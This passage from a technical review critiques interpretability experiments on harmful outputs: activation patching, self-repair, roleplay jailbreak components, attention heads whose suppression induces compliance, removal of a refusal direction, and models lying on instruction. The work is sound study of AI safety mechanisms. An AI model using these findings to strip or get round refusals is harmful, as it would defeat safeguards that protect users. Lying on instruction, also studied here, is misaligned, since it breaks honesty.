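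The argument is weaker for the components that do the repairing, such as the backup that noising ranked 128th. Rushing and Nanda also found that repair varies greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeds the original contribution, so removing the head improves the prediction. They warn that repair may be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and an investigator studying one jailbreak uses a narrow set.

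### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues' method for finding dormant backups, ranks candidates by how much their ablation effect grows once a known primary set has been ablated. It measures the change across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens with high probability under the intact model, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify the right answer.

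In GPT-2 small, the primary set is the three name movers. Of the 141 remaining candidate heads, eight are documented backups. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other candidate, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Basis of the ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best intact-model score, a refined form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
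| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Even with a value of 0.941, many of the top-ranked heads can be wrong when only 8 of 141 candidates are right. The study also reports average precision, which is the share of true backups among the heads ranked at or above a given backup, averaged over the backups. It was 0.557 for conditional co-ablation and 0.098 for the best intact-model score. The method therefore produces a useful shortlist, but many heads on it are not documented backups.

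The test also favours the method somewhat, because conditional co-ablation works in much the same way as the procedure Wang and colleagues used to identify the backups, which was to remove the name movers and look for heads that then affected the output. Agreement between the two shows that conditional co-ablation works without a score that specifies the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that the eight heads are the complete set.

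The controls are more convincing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With the 16 closest matches as the primary set, the probability fell to 0.40, no better than chance. The method therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to how badly the model is damaged. In another control, holding the layer-normalisation divisor fixed raised the probability to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result either.

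They also tested whether the top eight heads produce the repair. After removing the name movers, they held those eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so the heads couldn't respond to the removal. The score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backup heads and 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely.

Evidence from outside the name task is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the ranking correlated positively with a direct measurement of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On repeated-text tasks in eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

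The method still needs a known primary set. For the name task, denoising would have supplied at least part of that set, since it ranks head 9.9 first. For an unfamiliar harmful answer, choosing the wrong set could produce a ranking as uninformative as those from the 16 control sets.

### Success through a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce false positives, especially when an experimenter patches a direction instead of a whole component. This kind of patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

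patched activation = receiving activation + (p_source − p_receiving) · v

Here v is the direction as a unit vector, and p is how far each run's activation extends along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even when the model doesn't use that direction for the task.

For example, suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers. The first number is 1 in the source run and −1 in the receiving run, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 in both runs, so they call its direction dormant.

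We now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The values of p are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to the receiving activation (−1, 0), giving (0, 1).

| What the experimenter patches | Resulting activation | Number that affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| both numbers (the whole component) | (1, 0) | 0 |
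| diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. It converts a difference that doesn't affect the output into a change in a number that is normally constant. Patching this one direction inside the component therefore has an effect, even though patching the whole component has none.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little to the task. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which repeatedly adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to make the model choose the wrong name.

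| Site patched | Fall in score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found inside the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The direction inside the MLP block seems to carry almost half of the signal, although patching the whole block slightly helps the right answer. Most of this direction's effect disappears when its disconnected part, which can't influence the output on its own, is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect, as expected of a direction that the model really uses.

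Each MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768 for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find a misleading direction in most MLP blocks that lie between a component that sends a signal and the component that receives it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check for a disconnected part would also reject good directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its internal activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number clearly carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues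 removed the disconnected part of that direction and patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

That result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened vector, although the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes the check. But the misleading diagonal direction then passes too, because only one direction can affect this network's output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check is reliable.

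Their objection to the GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. The direction in the MLP block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as finding nothing. A large percentage fall in the score can also mean little. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the score falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that reliably accounts for half the score matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

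Despite the dispute over the term "illusion", Wu and colleagues also concluded that the MLP block holds hardly any information about name position, and that the signal enters the residual stream mainly through the attention heads of layer 8. Patching a direction in any single one of those heads changed no answers, but patching a direction in their combined output produced the intended answer in about 48% of cases.

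An optimised search can mislead a safety investigator by returning a direction for "willingness to comply" from a component that the model doesn't use to decide. Patching the whole component, as Makelov and colleagues did, is an easy check for this error. If patching the component and patching the direction give different results, that doesn't prove the direction is misleading, because a component can contain several signals that cancel out. But the investigator needs more evidence before naming that component as the cause.

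### How the corruption method changes the result

The choice of receiving run can also make a site look more important than it is. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise, as causal tracing does, with replacing the key tokens with similar ones.

Zhang and Nanda first used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts. Earlier causal tracing had suggested that the model retrieves facts in its early-to-middle MLP blocks, at the last token of the subject. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time, they reproduced the earlier peak in the restoration effect around layer 16. The peak was hardly visible when they replaced the subject with a different one instead. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

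On the name task, they could compare the results with the known circuit. They corrupted the second "John", either by replacing the token or by adding noise, then patched each head in turn. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the score, replacing the token detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while adding noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Every head that either method detected belonged to the circuit, so the main problem on this task was missed heads.

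Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt the model, although this head helps by detecting the repeated name. It is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first had largely disappeared. Replacing the token instead preserved the name movers' attention pattern, with the two names exchanging roles.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism the experiment is meant to measure. They don't conclude that noise inflates every result, and in some arithmetic tasks replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Without a known circuit, it is hard to tell which method's result is right, so a site that appears important under only one method is a weak candidate for a cause.

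### Activations the model does not normally produce

Patching between two ordinary prompts can also put a model in an unfamiliar state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, start with a geometric example. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They prove that some patch of this kind will leave the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

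They then measured the problem in real models with three common techniques: moving activations along the average difference between two groups, rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Whole-component patches raise a related problem, because the copied activation is natural in its own run but may produce an unnatural residual stream when combined with the rest of the receiving run.

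An unfamiliar activation is sometimes harmless. If a patch adds a vector d to the activation h, and the next operation multiplies by a matrix W for which Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh and nothing afterwards changes. Later layers are also unaffected if they respond only to the sign of a number and the patch makes a positive number larger. In these cases the experiment is still a fair test of what the activation does to the output.

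In harmful cases, the unfamiliar activation switches on a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs. The output may then match the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason, as with the diagonal patch. The patch may also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. For example, a patch that restores refusal on 50 test prompts could make the model refuse harmless questions outside the test set.

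Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If a developer wants only to show that adding a certain vector makes the model refuse, it matters little whether the model ever produces the resulting activation by itself, but it matters a great deal if an investigator claims that the vector explains a particular past refusal. To reduce the divergence, they added a penalty for unnatural activations to the search for directions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the patched activations closer to normal ones without reducing the accuracy of the interventions. They present it as a first step, since an activation can be close to normal and still trigger the wrong pathway.

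### From one name to a harmful answer

The name task is convenient for reasons that rarely apply to unsafe outputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the right answer is one token, success is easy to score, and the experimenter can vary names, places and sentence patterns separately. The 26 heads also fall into groups with distinct functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that the components involved in other models and tasks may not form such clear groups, which would make interaction effects much harder to interpret.

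The circuit shows that removing the heads that normally produce a behaviour can leave it almost intact, and that patching a direction can change the score through a component that otherwise contributes almost nothing. Both failures occurred in a model that was trained on ordinary text and not designed to make the method fail. Larger models share the structures involved, such as the residual stream and layer normalisation, and self-repair appeared in models with billions of parameters. Investigators of unsafe outputs therefore have good reason to test for both failures.

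It is unclear how often they occur in studies of refusal. GPT-2 small has no safety training, so it has no learned refusal to examine. For large models, there is no agreed list of the components that produce refusal to check results against, so a figure like 0.941 cannot be calculated.

Some of the circuit's structure carries over to related tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and found that about 78% of the most important heads were also used in a second task. But a small change to the sentences can make the algorithm fail. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead. A jailbreak may differ from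 an ordinary harmful request by far more than one added sentence.

Harmful answers are also harder to test because they are longer. In the name task, the behaviour is a single token. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model computes each one from a text that includes those it has already written. It can open with "Sure" and then decline, or begin with a warning and then give the instructions. A patch that lowers the logit of "Sure" may also leave the model just as likely to begin with "Here are the steps". The experimenter can only tell whether a patch prevents the harm by letting the model finish its answer and judging the content.

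## Experiments that swap activations between safe and unsafe prompts

When researchers have no known circuit to check against, their explanation of why a model gave a harmful answer depends heavily on which pair of prompts they choose.

### Swapping a keyword

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, tested six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families. Their harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a widely used dataset. A language model made a harmless version of each prompt by changing as few words as possible, so a request for a tutorial on making a bomb became one for a tutorial on making a book. The researchers ran the harmful prompt, replaced one component's activation with its activation from the harmless prompt, and recorded the next-token probabilities.

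They scored each patch on the whole vocabulary instead of two chosen tokens. The L1 distance between two runs is the absolute difference in a token's probability, added up over all tokens. It is 0 when the runs make the same prediction and 2 when their predictions don't overlap at all. The score is

indirect effect = distance(harmful run, harmless run) − distance(patched run, harmless run)

A positive value means that the patch brought the prediction closer to the one for the harmless prompt.

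In all six models, late layers had positive effects, middle layers had effects near zero, and the last layer had a negative effect. When the researchers patched attention and MLP blocks separately, the positive effects came from late MLP blocks. These effects were about 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.15 in the two 7B models, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most attention blocks had almost no effect. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful answers arise mainly from failures in late MLP blocks, which pass a signal to a small set of neurons in the last layer that determines whether the model complies.

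### Other explanations of the late-layer effect

The score can't tell a harmful answer from a refusal. In this invented example, the model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one:

| Next token | Harmless run | Harmful run | Harmful run after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "I" (as in "I can't") | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Here" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The distance to the harmless run falls from 1.4 to 0.6, so the indirect effect is 0.8. Ganguli and Moraffah take a positive value to mean that the component contributes to harmful behaviour. In this example, however, the patch made the model more likely to comply with the harmful request, so the component had been supporting the refusal. On a prompt that the model answers, a positive value could come from a change in wording alone, such as "Here" becoming "Sure".

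The predicted tokens that the paper lists for one pair suggest another explanation. After the prompt about making a bomb, the most likely next token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "calor". Patching layer 22 or 24 changed it to "shelter", and patching the last layer changed it to "shell". Ganguli and Moraffah describe this as bypassing the safety guardrails. But the tokens look like continuations of "bomb", as in "bomb calorimeter", "bomb shelter" and "bombshell", so the model was probably still completing the user's sentence and had not begun to answer it.

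Keyword swaps, such as between bombs and cakes or firearms and computers, change the topic as well as the harm, and a patch carries over both differences. Some pairs differ less in topic, such as one that changes "exploit" to "identify" in a request about software vulnerabilities. A change of topic alone might produce the same pattern, since late MLP blocks help choose the next word in any text. Four of the six models are base versions, which haven't had the later training that teaches refusal, and they show the late-layer effect too. A control pair with two harmless topics, such as a cake and a book, would show how much of the effect is related to harm.

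Patching the last quarter of the prompt's tokens had by far the largest effect, which also has a simple explanation. Several of the published pairs differ only near the end, and patching tokens before the first changed word can't have any effect. The paper instead suggests that the effect is largest there because phrases that make a harmful request seem harmless can come at the end.

The negative effect in the last layer could also occur without a gate. In the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, late MLP blocks lowered the logit of the leading token. If the last block does the same here, copying its output from the harmless run would lower the logit of that run's leading token.

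The paper also leaves unclear what the layer-level patch replaced. It describes the patch as replacing all hidden states at a layer. If these were the full residual stream at every position, the rest of the computation would match the harmless run, and every layer would show the maximum effect. The reported effects are mostly near zero, so the patch must have replaced something smaller. The MLP and attention patches are described more clearly, and their results support the modest claim that, for these pairs, late MLP outputs affect the next token more than attention outputs do.

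### Sparse or distributed

Ganguli and Moraffah also looked for individual neurons by splitting each MLP block's output into pieces (for a model with a width of 2,048, 1,024 pieces of two numbers each) and patching one piece at a time. No single piece had a statistically significant effect, although whole MLP blocks did. They infer that a highly sparse set of neurons mediates the harmful behaviour.

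A distributed mechanism would also produce this result. If 1,024 pieces share an effect of 0.15 equally, each has an effect of about 0.00015, too small to stand out from noise. The effects in the study were on the order of 0.0001. In a sparse mechanism, a few pieces should have large individual effects, unless they can replace one another.

The study plots only the average effect for each layer, which can't show whether the effect comes from one piece or many. If one piece carried the whole 0.15 and the other 1,023 did nothing, the average would still be 0.00015. To tell the difference, researchers would need to look at the largest single effects, or patch growing groups of pieces and count how many are needed to reproduce the effect of the whole block, as Vig and colleagues did with neurons in GPT-2.

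### Roleplay prompts, part by part

To explain why a model complied, it is better to keep the harmful request the same and change whatever got it past the refusal. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this for roleplay jailbreaks, which surround a harmful request with a fictional role and situation. They tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks. For each request, they wrote a benign counterpart by hand with the same topic, grammatical form and requested format, and put both versions into the same roleplay text.

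The roleplay removed most refusals. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0–99.4% of the plain harmful requests, but only 0–10.4% of the same requests inside a roleplay, averaged over four roleplay texts. Chowdhury and colleagues then divided each text into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. These are the averages for three of the models:

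| Parts around the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| none | 13.9% |
| persona | 17.7% |
| scenario | 19.3% |
| closing instructions | 26.4% |
| persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| persona and closing instructions | 50.9% |
| scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% |
| all three | 80.2% |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 percentage points, and the closing instructions alone add 12.5. Together they add 51.9, far more than the sum of their separate effects, 17.9. Applying the four-score formula for the interaction effect to parts of the prompt instead of parts of the model gives 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points. An experimenter would therefore see a small effect from adding the scenario to a plain request, but a large one if the request already had the closing instructions.

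### Harm at the request and at the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues next asked whether roleplay hides the harm from the model. They averaged the residual stream over the harmful requests and over their benign counterparts, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector is the contrast between harmful and benign. They calculated it at the tokens of the request and again at the answer-start tokens, the few formatting tokens that tell the model to begin its reply. Then they measured how much of the plain prompts' contrast remained under roleplay:

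share kept = (roleplay contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast)

For example, if the plain contrast is (4, 0) and the roleplay contrast is (3, 1), the share kept is 12 / 16 = 0.75. The 1 in the roleplay contrast doesn't affect the share because the plain contrast is zero in that direction. The table gives the results for the late layers of three models.

| Benchmark | At the request, refusal lost | At the answer start, refusal lost | At the answer start, refusal kept |
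|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

When a jailbreak succeeds, the model still represents the request differently from its benign counterpart, but little of that difference is present where the model begins to answer. More of it is present there when the jailbreak fails and the model refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation, and it places the failure after the model has detected harm. This is consistent with *From Detection to Refusal*, which describes attention heads that detect harm and influence other heads that push the model towards refusing.

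These figures are correlations, and some come from small groups. Under one roleplay text, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused only four of the AdvBench requests in the comparison. The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also had a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

Another problem is that the contrast between harmful and benign prompts can shrink either because the model represents the harmful prompt as more benign or because it represents the benign one as more harmful. The share of the contrast that remains would be the same in both cases. When the scenario and closing instructions of one roleplay text surrounded benign requests, 31.4% of Llama's answers contained harmful content and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

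### Replacing activations in both directions

To test for a causal effect, Chowdhury and colleagues first shifted the answer-start activations towards their average on prompts without a given part of the roleplay, leaving the prompt itself unchanged. When the prompt had no persona, shifting away from the scenario lowered harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and shifting away from the closing instructions lowered them by 10.9 to 35.0. The scenario shift also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so it made those models refuse more in general.

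They then used patching to look for specific sites in Llama-3.1-8B. Each patch copied an activation between two versions of the same request, one with a particular part of the roleplay and one without it. They chose the sites using one set of requests and tested them on others. In the table, noising copies the activation from the version without the part into the version with it, and denoising does the reverse.

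| Site | Part added or removed | Fall in harmful answers from noising | Rise from denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | scenario | 56.2 points | 20.5 points |
| MLP block in layer 10 | closing instructions | 33.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Three heads in layer 12 | closing instructions | 29.5 points | 1.2 points |

Random groups of three heads from the same layers did not reproduce the reductions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing those layers in general.

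Removing the contribution of the heads in layer 12 prevents many harmful answers, but supplying it to a prompt without the closing instructions produces almost none. The interaction effect is 29.5 − 1.2 = 28.3 points, nearly the whole noising effect. These heads evidently work together with something else that the closing instructions change. Part of the gap between the two effects may also come from scoring each answer only as harmful or not harmful.

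In another test, on 32 requests, replacing the layer-10 MLP block lowered the rate of harmful answers by 40.6 percentage points, replacing the layer-12 heads lowered it by 34.4, and replacing both lowered it by 53.1. The joint effect is 21.9 points less than the sum of the separate effects. That could mean that a later step depends on both sites, or that few harmful answers were left to prevent. The MLP block doesn't seem to act through the heads, because its effect stayed the same when the researchers held the heads at their original outputs.

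Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to find out what the layer-15 heads do. When they copied the heads' outputs from a prompt that asked the model to carry out the activity into one that asked for an analysis, the rate of harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed the rate, so the heads may respond to wording. The researchers therefore claim that the heads influence compliance but leave open what function they serve.

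The final tests used 258 requests that were not used to choose the sites. However, at least 230 of them had appeared in earlier analyses, and those analyses could have influenced which layers the researchers searched. The results are therefore good evidence that the effects persist on other requests, but a fresh set would have provided more independent evidence. Errors by the language model that judged the answers are unlikely to explain the largest effect, since 145 of its 516 verdicts would have to change to erase it.

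### Other searches for attention heads

Three more studies from 2026 looked for the attention heads behind successful jailbreaks, and they found them at different depths.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue a text already in progress. Path patching in Llama-2-7B-Chat identified a few attention heads in layers 15–17 and 25–27. The score used to rank heads, as printed, would be highest for heads that have no effect, because the patch is applied to the refusing run and outputs that stay close to a refusal score high. The code presumably did something else, but the later ablations are stronger evidence of these heads' role.

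Deng and colleagues call some of these heads safety heads because zeroing them made the jailbreak succeed more often. Zeroing others, the continuation heads, made it succeed less often. Single heads had clear effects, and groups usually had larger ones. On AdvBench, the jailbreak succeeded on 16.0% of requests before amplification. Amplifying one safety head lowered this to 11.7%, two to 4.8% and three to 4.4%. Amplifying one continuation head raised it to 53.9%. The models wrote only 32 tokens per answer, so the judge scored little more than the opening of each one.

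Heads that pass the same test can have different functions. Deng and colleagues reversed the usual task, so that the model had to accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. This separates recognising harm from refusing. Switching off the safety heads in Llama-2 lowered its recognition of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them lowered recognition from 97.1% to as little as 44.6%, apparently because the model refused requests it should have accepted. The safety heads seem to support recognition in Llama-2 and refusal in Qwen2.5.

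In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared harmful requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. They found such pairs in only 176 of about 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-8B, and 378 on Llama-2-7B. They then measured how strongly each attention head pushed towards refusal, using a direction explained in the next section. About 20 heads in each model, mostly in layers 0–3, pushed towards refusal on the plain request but much less on the jailbroken one. A similar number, mostly in layers 5–12, pushed harder on the jailbroken request.

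When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight heads from the first group on plain harmful requests, Llama-3 complied with 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 with 81.6%. Suppressing about 20 random heads produced compliance on only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing the selected heads is therefore enough to cause compliance, but Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may work differently. They suppressed the heads by subtracting a vector they chose, which may not match what a jailbreak does. Restoring the same heads during a successful jailbreak would test whether the jailbreak depended on suppressing them.

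The second group of heads is relevant to whether the model still represents the harm. When the model was under attack, suppressing these heads weakened the refusal signal in the middle layers by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. Most of the signal therefore comes from other sources, possibly including the MLP blocks that Yin and colleagues did not test. A detector that reads such activations in Llama-3 scored 0.888 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless prompts, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals.

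*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train models to behave the same way when the text around a request changes. Its preliminary experiments tested whether a jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request and towards the surrounding text. Attention shifted in this way in all three models examined, but just as much when the model refused as when it complied.

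Gautam and colleagues then intervened on selected heads. Partly reducing or amplifying the heads' outputs had weak and inconsistent effects. Completely removing the outputs of a group of heads made the model comply with far fewer jailbroken requests, while its answers to benign requests changed little. They infer that the mechanism is more distributed than they originally thought. The yes-or-no measure of compliance could also explain why partial and full removal had different effects.

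| Study | Where the effect was | Single or joint intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and Moraffah | late MLP blocks | one block at a time |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | MLP block in layer 10, heads in layers 12 and 15 | one MLP block, or three heads together |
| Deng and colleagues | heads in layers 15–17 and 25–27 | one head, with more effect from two or three |
| Yin and colleagues | heads mostly in layers 0–3 | about eight heads together |
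| Gautam and colleagues | heads whose output the jailbreak changes most | a group of heads, removed completely |

The Llama models in the middle three rows each have 32 layers, so their layer numbers are comparable. Two of the studies used the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Yin and colleagues classified heads only in layers 0–14 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, so they could not have found the heads in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for heads only in layers 10–15, 27 and 28, and patched only the answer-start tokens. Changes in early heads could also cause the changes that other studies found in later heads. The studies used different jailbreaks, so the models may fail in more than one way.

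One experiment in the consistency-training paper concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Gautam and colleagues took a model trained to resist such suggestions and copied one of its residual-stream activations, at the last token of a late layer, into the original model. They used only questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original got wrong, and the patch corrected 78% of them. The components that produced the correction could be anywhere before that point, because the patch replaced the whole residual stream there.

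### Lying on instruction

Patching studies of lying have an advantage over those of harmful answers, because researchers can check a true-or-false answer without a judge. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told Llama-2-70B-Chat either to be honest or to lie about simple statements, such as facts about cities or chemical elements. They kept only statements that a smaller model could label correctly and confidently, so that wrong answers would result from the instruction rather than ignorance.

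The lying model gave the correct answer about 2% of the time. When Campbell and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 320 attention heads in layers 19–23 with those from the honest run, accuracy rose to 63%. They left out one head at a time from this patch and found 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46 raised accuracy to 83%, more than patching all 320, probably because some of the others made the correct answer less likely.

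The effect is concentrated in a few heads but spread over many token positions. The 46 heads are less than 1% of the model's heads, and the patch covered the last 25 tokens of the prompt. Patching the same heads at the last token alone raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 8.8%, while patching them at the last five tokens raised it to 35.2%.

Campbell and colleagues chose the heads using 50 scientific statements and one lying prompt, then patched the same heads on other topics and prompts. With one new prompt, the patch raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2.5% to 98.1%. With the original prompt, accuracy after patching was only 40.2% on inventions and 46.0% on chemical elements, both worse than guessing, although the honest model also did poorly on the elements.

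They patched in the other direction too, and the results depended on the lying prompt. With the original prompt, copying the heads' honest activations into the lying run closed 86% of the gap in accuracy on scientific facts, and copying their lying activations into the honest run closed 84%. With a second prompt, which asked for deceptive answers, honest activations raised the deceptive run's accuracy on questions about companies from 2.3% to 97.7%, but deceptive activations lowered the honest run's accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%.

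*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) studied the steps by which Llama-3.1-8B produces a lie, by asking it to lie in answer to factual questions and setting components to zero. Zeroing the MLP blocks in roughly the first 15 layers at the formatting tokens just before the answer often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention from these tokens to the subject of the question disrupted the lie at around layer 10, and blocking their attention to the instruction to lie disrupted it at around layers 11 and 12. The last token appeared to collect the combined information at around layer 13.

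Huan and colleagues then searched greedily for heads to remove, adding one head to the set at a time. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered its rate of false answers to the level of its ordinary mistakes. This intervention removes the heads jointly and uses zero ablation, which can put the model in an unusual state. They partly account for this by scoring gibberish separately from lies and checking that the model returned to correct answers.

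Both studies located the heads by explicitly instructing the model to lie, but an investigator would usually be more interested in a lie that nobody requested. Campbell and colleagues call their setting a toy scenario and suggest that the heads might represent the truth of the statement, the intention to lie or something more general, such as which answer token to write. Huan and colleagues also tested a simulated salesperson who has a reason to mislead customers. They controlled honesty there by adding a direction to the model's activations, which shows that honesty can be changed but doesn't identify the heads that produced the lie.

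Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens specifically for lying, because truthful answers did not depend on them in the same way. The roleplay experiments cast doubt on this. They patched the same kind of tokens in the same model, and the sites that mattered were in layers 10, 12 and 15, within the range that mattered for lying. Perhaps these layers combine a question with any instruction about how to answer it. A truthful task that also requires combining the two, such as naming the capital of a neighbouring country, would be a better control than a direct question.

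## Experiments that remove or add a refusal direction

The experiments on harmful prompts described so far mostly replaced the outputs of particular attention heads or MLP blocks. Other experiments change one direction in the residual stream, regardless of which components wrote to it. These led to the best-known claim about refusal, that a single direction controls it.

### Estimating and removing a direction

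Researchers usually estimate a refusal direction in much the same way that Chowdhury and colleagues calculated their contrast between harmful and benign requests, by subtracting average activations at one layer and token position:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This vector is the difference of means. Dividing it by its length gives a vector of length 1, written r̂. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtract the part of x that lies along it, called its projection:

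x' = x − (x · r̂) r̂

For example, if the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2), then r is (3, 4), its length is 5 and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, 2) extends 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4 units along r̂. Removing the direction gives (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), which extends 0 units along r̂. Adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

Both operations edit the activation directly instead of copying one from another run. Removal is a kind of zero ablation because it sets the component along r̂ to zero, which is not typical even of harmless requests, whose average here is 2.8 units along r̂. Addition shifts every prompt's activations by the same amount, and Grant and colleagues found that such shifts can produce activations unlike the model's natural ones.

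### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then used separate prompts to choose the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal, provided that adding it also caused refusal and that removing it changed little on harmless prompts. This selection favoured directions that would pass the later removal and addition tests, although those tests used new prompts.

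The first test removed the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. The second test added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

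Arditi and colleagues also measured harmful answers to 159 requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message.

| Model | Direction intact, system prompt | Direction removed, system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
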